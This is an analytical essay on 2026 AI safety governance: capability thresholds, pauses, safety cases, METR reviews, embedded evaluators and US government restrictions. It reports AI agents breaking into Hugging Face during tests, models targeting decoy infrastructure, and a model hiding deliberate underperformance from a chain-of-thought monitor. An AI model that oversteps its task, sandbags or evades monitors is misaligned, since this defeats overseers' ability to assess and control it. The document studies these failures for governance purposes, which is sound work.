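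OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarises the further evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score was probably inflated, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

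OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break out of the protections in a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

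An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence that Astra cannot solve challenges this hard. If it had a 35% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it would fail all seven about 5% of the time (0.65^7).

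OpenAI could have reasonably argued for a rating of High rather than Critical, because one of its two definitions of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and its experts' published tests covered one browser and one operating system. In the BSE crisis, similar ambiguity became a reason to wait. OpenAI chose the more restrictive reading, even though doing so delayed an important product.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after the first finding. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people defending computer systems. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about the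 safeguards to make its recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the framework, "leadership" could mean the chief executive or anyone the chief executive had designated.

That same month, there was a dispute over who was doing this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever was right, somebody tested Astra and got the result to people who could act on it within days, much faster than most of the public bodies that received warnings about pandemics or aircraft.

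### What the tests changed and what a breach had already changed

Astra's rating came soon after a serious accident. Earlier that summer, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models other than Astra when the AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in and again after the Astra finding, so some changes that look like a response to the evaluation had already begun.

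OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in training as part of a response to both events. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* linked the pause specifically to the break-in. The table gives the most likely trigger for each step.

| What OpenAI did | Main trigger |
|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach |
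| Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Hugging Face breach |
| Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Astra finding |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | Astra finding |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited access to advanced cyber capabilities at release | Astra finding |

The evaluation therefore had a real effect, most clearly on who could use Astra and under what supervision. But the broadest interruption of training followed an accident. An accident is harder for a company to dispute than a prediction based on a test, and this one had an outside victim. It may also have made the Astra finding easier to accept. A month earlier, OpenAI's leaders might have thought it far-fetched that a model would attack real systems during a test, but they could not think so after the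 Hugging Face accident. One case cannot show whether OpenAI would have reacted as strongly to the evaluation alone.

Some of the new controls are stronger than anything in the framework's procedure for approving a release. An automated system now checks for signs that a model is gaining unauthorised access, stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored.

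The breach also led OpenAI to create a new test, which placed decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This was useful evidence for the release, but six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

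According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now also has a "blocking" alignment evaluation that must come before internal use of Astra and similar models, and therefore before any decision to release them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections in the same order: sandboxes during research, alignment tests before internal use, and safeguards against misuse at release.

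### A finding without a threshold

The system card also reports that Astra has much more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it reveals in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Many of OpenAI's safeguards depend on reading that reasoning. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company probably could not catch it reliably.

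A model that can fail a test on purpose can look less capable than it is, which matters for every other result. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement partly on the basis of such tests.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this ability. It classes deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research categories, with only "potential" responses. One is to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Another is to require that the argument for the safeguards still holds if the model can evade them in the ways OpenAI has discovered. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and was continuing to investigate.

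Both findings were in the same document and about the same model. The hacking finding had a threshold and led to a pause and restricted access, while the monitoring finding led mainly to more research. Similarly, a single audit at the Louvre led to stronger display cases but not a stronger window. OpenAI did have reasons to treat the findings differently. Most of the evasion occurred when researchers told Astra to evade, and a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack on the decoys. Still, if a threshold had been agreed beforehand, someone would have had to decide whether those reasons were good enough for release.

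### Who decides at Anthropic

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called OpenAI's slowdown "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Although Anthropic had changed its policy a great deal that February, it replied that its commitment to safe development had not changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing and releasing models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and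 the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who are supposed to protect its public mission.

The procedure changes if a comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The company might conclude, for example, that its model is dangerous but adds little to the danger because rivals offer similar ones. The board and the trust must then both approve the report.

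Requiring more signatures here is sensible because any company can argue that others would do the same thing anyway, and the argument is most tempting when competition is fierce. The trustees also have less to gain from a release than the executives. But someone has to decide whether the comparison played a major or minor role, and under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. An officer who wanted to avoid the extra approval could present the comparison as a minor point.

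OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit OpenAI more than Anthropic's policy limits Anthropic, but OpenAI's board does not have to approve the change first.

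Timing is another weakness of Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis appears. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about individual models, so someone should have considered the risk earlier, but outsiders may learn the reasons only afterwards.

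### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

In October 2024, Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". If the safeguards were late, the company would have had to stop and wait. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, from 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment.

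The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping people who have basic scientific training make biological weapons, and lists the protections each one requires. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause may achieve little. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

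Suppose five developers each have a model that a terrorist group could use to cause a loss of 1,000 million, and there is a 20% chance that such a group will try and succeed. The group needs only one of the models, so if a single developer withdraws its model, the expected loss remains 200 million. If all five withdraw theirs, the expected loss falls to zero, which is worthwhile as long as each withdrawal costs less than 40 million. Because the public benefits only if all five act, this is harder than the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough.

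The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers' security made no difference to the victim. A company that pauses to repair its test environment prevents its own accidents, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, where it promises to report the absolute risk from its models even when it thinks they add little to the total.

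Anthropic has kept narrower commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs.

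The second of these commitments could help several companies slow down together, since each could promise to be careful if the rest are. But the condition is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If a company has five competitors and an independent 90% chance of getting that evidence about each one, its chance of getting it about all five is 59%. At 70% each, the chance is 17%. Outside the situations these commitments cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice to its executives.

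Defenders of the change also argue that it encourages honesty, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it forces the company to stop work. Suppose a company would eventually lose 1,000 million by wrongly denying that a model had crossed. If admitting a crossing means a pause that costs 400 million, the company can expect to gain from the admission only when the probability of a crossing exceeds 40%. If it means safeguards that cost 50 million, the probability need only exceed 5%. If an evaluation left the probability at 20%, the company would therefore deny the crossing to avoid a pause, but admit it if it only had to improve its safeguards.

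When a finding would force a drastic step, assessors are under pressure not to make it, as wildlife biologists were when one word in their opinions could stop a dam. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much room for judgement assessors can have. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and noted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a constant pace of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic nevertheless announced in November that it had met the threshold. Crossing it no longer always requires a pause, so the announcement is what we would predict if assessors are more honest when a finding doesn't force a drastic step.

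Critics reply that an honest admission is of limited use if the company doesn't have to give something up as a result. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME in February that without clear thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A company can also keep the pause and reduce the temptation to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. In the example, the company sets the bar at 40% because the people who judge the evidence also bear the cost of a pause. If the trustees or an outside body judged the evidence, the cost to the company would have less influence on the judgment.

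The Astra case is some evidence for the critics. OpenAI declared that its model had crossed the Critical threshold even though its framework called for a "halt" at that point, so a serious consequence does not always stop a company from admitting a result. But OpenAI could decide how much work to halt and what would satisfy the standard, and it had safeguards ready by the time it confirmed the rating. A company that expected to stop work for a year might have interpreted Irregular's results differently.

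### Comparing the policies

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes tests that should give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". If a model reaches that level, staff prepare a safety case, and a corporate governance body reviews it before external release. For some capabilities that could speed up AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. An earlier version gave examples of suitable bodies, including an AGI Safety Council at DeepMind and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google.

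A hurried executive will find it harder to overrule a committee than an adviser. But a committee can make it unclear who is answerable, as happened when two British departments shared the job of preparing for a flu pandemic. OpenAI's policy identifies the final decision-maker but gives the committee that studies the evidence no power to stop a release. Anthropic's policy divides the authority between two people and does not specify what happens if they disagree.

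In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in hazardous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved considerably by adopting practices already in use. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which it would pause development.

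Stelling and colleagues' criteria for ownership include a named owner for each major risk, an executive risk officer, and a protocol for go/no-go decisions. A company can meet one of these without meeting the others. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a fairly clear go/no-go procedure, but it makes the chief executive the final judge of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks alike. A chief executive has little time to study each risk and will depend on what subordinates write, as the Nimrod's group captain did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest role in either policy to an executive risk officer. But the officer also approves releases together with the chief executive, and so can't check those decisions independently.

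The grades apply to documents, and companies have since changed some of them. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. A policy can also be better or worse than the company's conduct. OpenAI's framework had no detailed Critical standard when the company needed one for Astra, but OpenAI slowed down anyway. The Ministry of Defence had a signed safety case for the Nimrod, but nobody had read it properly.

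## AI safety cases and the outsiders who review them

The company that wants to use an AI model normally writes the argument that the model is safe enough to use. Anthropic writes these arguments at length and lets METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read private versions and publish criticism. METR has found mistakes this way, but it cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

### What the argument has to show

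A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards would catch an attempt, or that the model has no tendency to try. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of models with wide access to sensitive systems make "a strong argument" that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The argument can rest mainly on what models cannot do while they are weak, but as they improve, the developer needs more evidence about monitoring and how the models tend to behave.

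An AI model, unlike a gas compressor on an oil platform, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose a developer argues that its model could not sabotage research, that monitors would notice, and that the model would not try, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which would undermine the evidence for all three arguments. If that made all three wrong, the chance of them all failing would rise to about 2.1%.

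Anthropic's first public attempt at such an argument was a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. It covered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or influencing decisions inside a government. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

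Anthropic has published broader Risk Reports since February 2026. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A reviewer of an oil platform's safety case would want to check the same thing about the platform.

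These reports contain the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case, but Anthropic does not need an outsider to accept them, whereas an offshore operator cannot work until its case is accepted. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. Outside review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. Even then, reviewers can receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the executives may already have approved it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it would probably be best in the long term for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

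### METR's reviews

METR conducted its first review from 20 August to 28 October 2025, when Opus 4 was already in public use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disputed the claim that Opus 4 would have to reason in writing to hide bad goals, since the model might have learned in training to leave such reasoning out. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results.

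The reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was valuable because such pressure could make a model's written reasoning look more innocent than it should. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

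An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic fixed more than the difference between these counts, because some of the issues in the published version were new. METR recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and develop harder tests for models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours.

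In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, this time that the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak. The reviewers knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, so they suspected there was more. They recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised tests and hid its reasoning. Anthropic revised its report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions. METR advised readers to use its review of the original, which let them see what Anthropic had argued before outsiders corrected it.

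METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer whose approval Anthropic needed before release would not have had that evidence.

The most critical review came in May and dealt with automated research, the danger that AI systems could take over scientific work and advance it faster than society can handle. Most of Anthropic's tests for this were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Someone who put the chance at 1% would therefore have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, which is not a very low risk.

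Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to employees whose answers implied more risk, and four of the five then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although METR saw only summaries. The method is biased even without pressure. If employees can misread a question in either direction, checking only the high answers corrects mistakes that overstate the risk but not those that understate it.

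METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests showed a less capable model and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It also objected that AI could speed up research enormously before replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

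The reviewers recommended a larger survey, more neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1%, and earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing option and to make clear that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements, so it removed one significant and one minor issue. These changes made the account of the survey accurate, but Anthropic still relied on the same survey.

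METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times, which may be because the conclusions were right, as METR's independent tests suggest. But Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the May review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, though reviewers who know about a veto may soften their criticism without being asked. METR still found the evidence inadequate, which suggests it did not soften this review much.

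### November 2026

The argument about automated research soon became more important. One way to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less certain sentence from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

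Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares its successive filings, which show its position changing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

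On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

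Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing.

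METR criticised the August report the same day. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

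The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates, so the answer depended on how sure someone had to be, and Anthropic made that judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, judged differently, concluding on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

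On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

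The documents don't show that METR's report forced the announcement five days later. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already warned that it was close, and it based the finding on its own expectations. METR may still have had some influence in private, because Anthropic must have seen the report before publication to decide which evidence to redact.

### What Anthropic has to do now

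Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy sets out plans that include ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Its own testers should become better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic must report on its progress, and at least one disinterested outside expert should review those reports.

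The finding also makes the narrower promises to delay more relevant, because those promises cover models that Anthropic expects to develop soon. However, they still depend on evidence about competitors.

It is less clear whether the rule on outside review of "highly capable" models now applies. The rule covers only models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on models it had not yet built. Anthropic could argue that no existing model triggers the rule, although this would be hard to reconcile with its plan to have the reports reviewed once it met the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can settle the matter by requesting a review.

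### Assessors inside the companies

METR's reviews of 2025 and early 2026 relied mostly on documents and answers that Anthropic chose to provide. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders also need to see how a company trains and uses its models. It points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

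In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The companies have since agreed to different terms with their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and later coverage describe Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements describe OpenAI's.

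| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Length | Continuing, according to Amodei's pledge | Fixed pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
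| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's loss of its veto over outside review is a clear improvement. As recently as 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff now working there. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

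OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will examine the company's tests for problems such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than his offer. A fixed scope helps by giving each assessor a definite question and limiting how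 many people can see sensitive information. But the company helps choose the question, so an assessor may notice a problem outside the agreed scope and have no right to pursue it.

Access also matters less if the assessors don't know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who believes evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

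### Publicity or the power to refuse

Supporters of the current arrangement can argue that publicity is enough. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure because METR asked a precise question and was going to publish its view of the answer. After METR reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, OpenAI extended that monitoring. Publicity also leaves the decision with the company, which can't later claim that an outsider approved the model.

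Regular publication can reveal problems that no reviewer knew to ask about. In August Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations through its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal.

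Publicity works less well when readers can't judge the evidence or act on it. In November, readers learned METR's overall conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors have legal remedies if a prospectus misleads them, but people an accident might harm have no comparable claim over a Risk Report.

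Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do what a bank supervisor does because it has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, and it could lose that access if it became too troublesome.

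The May review shows how the power to withhold acceptance might help. METR wrote that without other evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and treated some of its objections as critical if Anthropic had not supplied that information. If Anthropic had needed METR's acceptance, it would have had a strong reason to run a better survey, which would have taken little effort. Because it didn't need that acceptance, Anthropic could continue using the model while METR published its objection.

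Such a power would have drawbacks. METR's first review took 69 days, and METR delivered the final drafts of its May review 52 days after starting. Waiting that long before every release would be expensive for a company that brings out several models a year, and in these cases it would have delayed models that METR considered low-risk. The reviewers would also face more pressure, as the wildlife biologists did. Executives might read the argument less carefully if they knew METR had to approve it, much as the Nimrod project team relied on its independent adviser.

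On this record, publicity is effective for correcting mistakes that the company is willing to admit. It is much less effective when the company and the reviewer disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Such disagreements matter more as models become capable enough that a wrong answer could be catastrophic. Anthropic could give METR the power to reject an inadequate argument while keeping the final decision about the model. But it could later withdraw that power by revising its policy, as it did with its promise to pause.

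## Government evaluators and legal power over AI releases

A legislature can give an outside reviewer lasting power over AI releases, whereas a company can take back any power it grants. In most governments so far, the public bodies that test AI models can only report what they find, and the officials who can restrict a model seldom run tests. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted new models from two companies. A cabinet member imposed the first restriction in response to research by a private company.

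### Testing without authority

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of a government department but is not a regulator. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. It can tell the company and ministers what it finds and publish some of the results, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the institute among the bodies that tried to defeat the safeguards of the company's model Fable 5 before the June release.

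The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements gave CAISI access to models but no authority over their release.

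In June, administration officials also told the centre to pause public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

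A tester without authority depends heavily on publicity, which is how METR got Anthropic to correct its reports. If the centre reports only in private, a company or a minister can ignore its findings with few consequences. But staff who work closely with the White House may reach someone who can act more easily, and some observers expect the change to bring the centre more money. Critics fear that officials will soften its conclusions to suit the industry or the president. American intelligence analysts have had the same argument about working close to those in power since the 1940s.

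### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The Hoover Institution describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had withdrawn. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

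The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers by 1 August. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let organisations such as banks and utilities strengthen their defences before attackers have similar tools. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

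The order makes one person responsible for classifying a model but nobody responsible for deciding what to do about the result. If the NSA's tests showed that a model could break into power stations, the agencies would share the result with the developer "as appropriate", and the developer would not have to reply. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or automated research.

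The time limit may be too short as well. METR has needed more than seven weeks for some of its reviews of Anthropic's evidence, while the government has at most 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the short time limit as a possible gap, along with developers who decline to take part and criteria that cover too few models. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds.

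### The restrictions of June and July

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different legal power to force two models off the market. The table lists the next month's decisions and the finding behind each.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Finding behind it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards | Lutnick, at Trump's direction |
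| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations | Government review of Anthropic's changes | The US government, with no official named |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Officials' view that it had "Mythos-like" abilities | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the export controls | Tests of new safeguards and a review of diversion risks | Lutnick, after agency heads had approved the changes |
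| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | Further testing by CAISI | Disputed between the White House and Axios' source |

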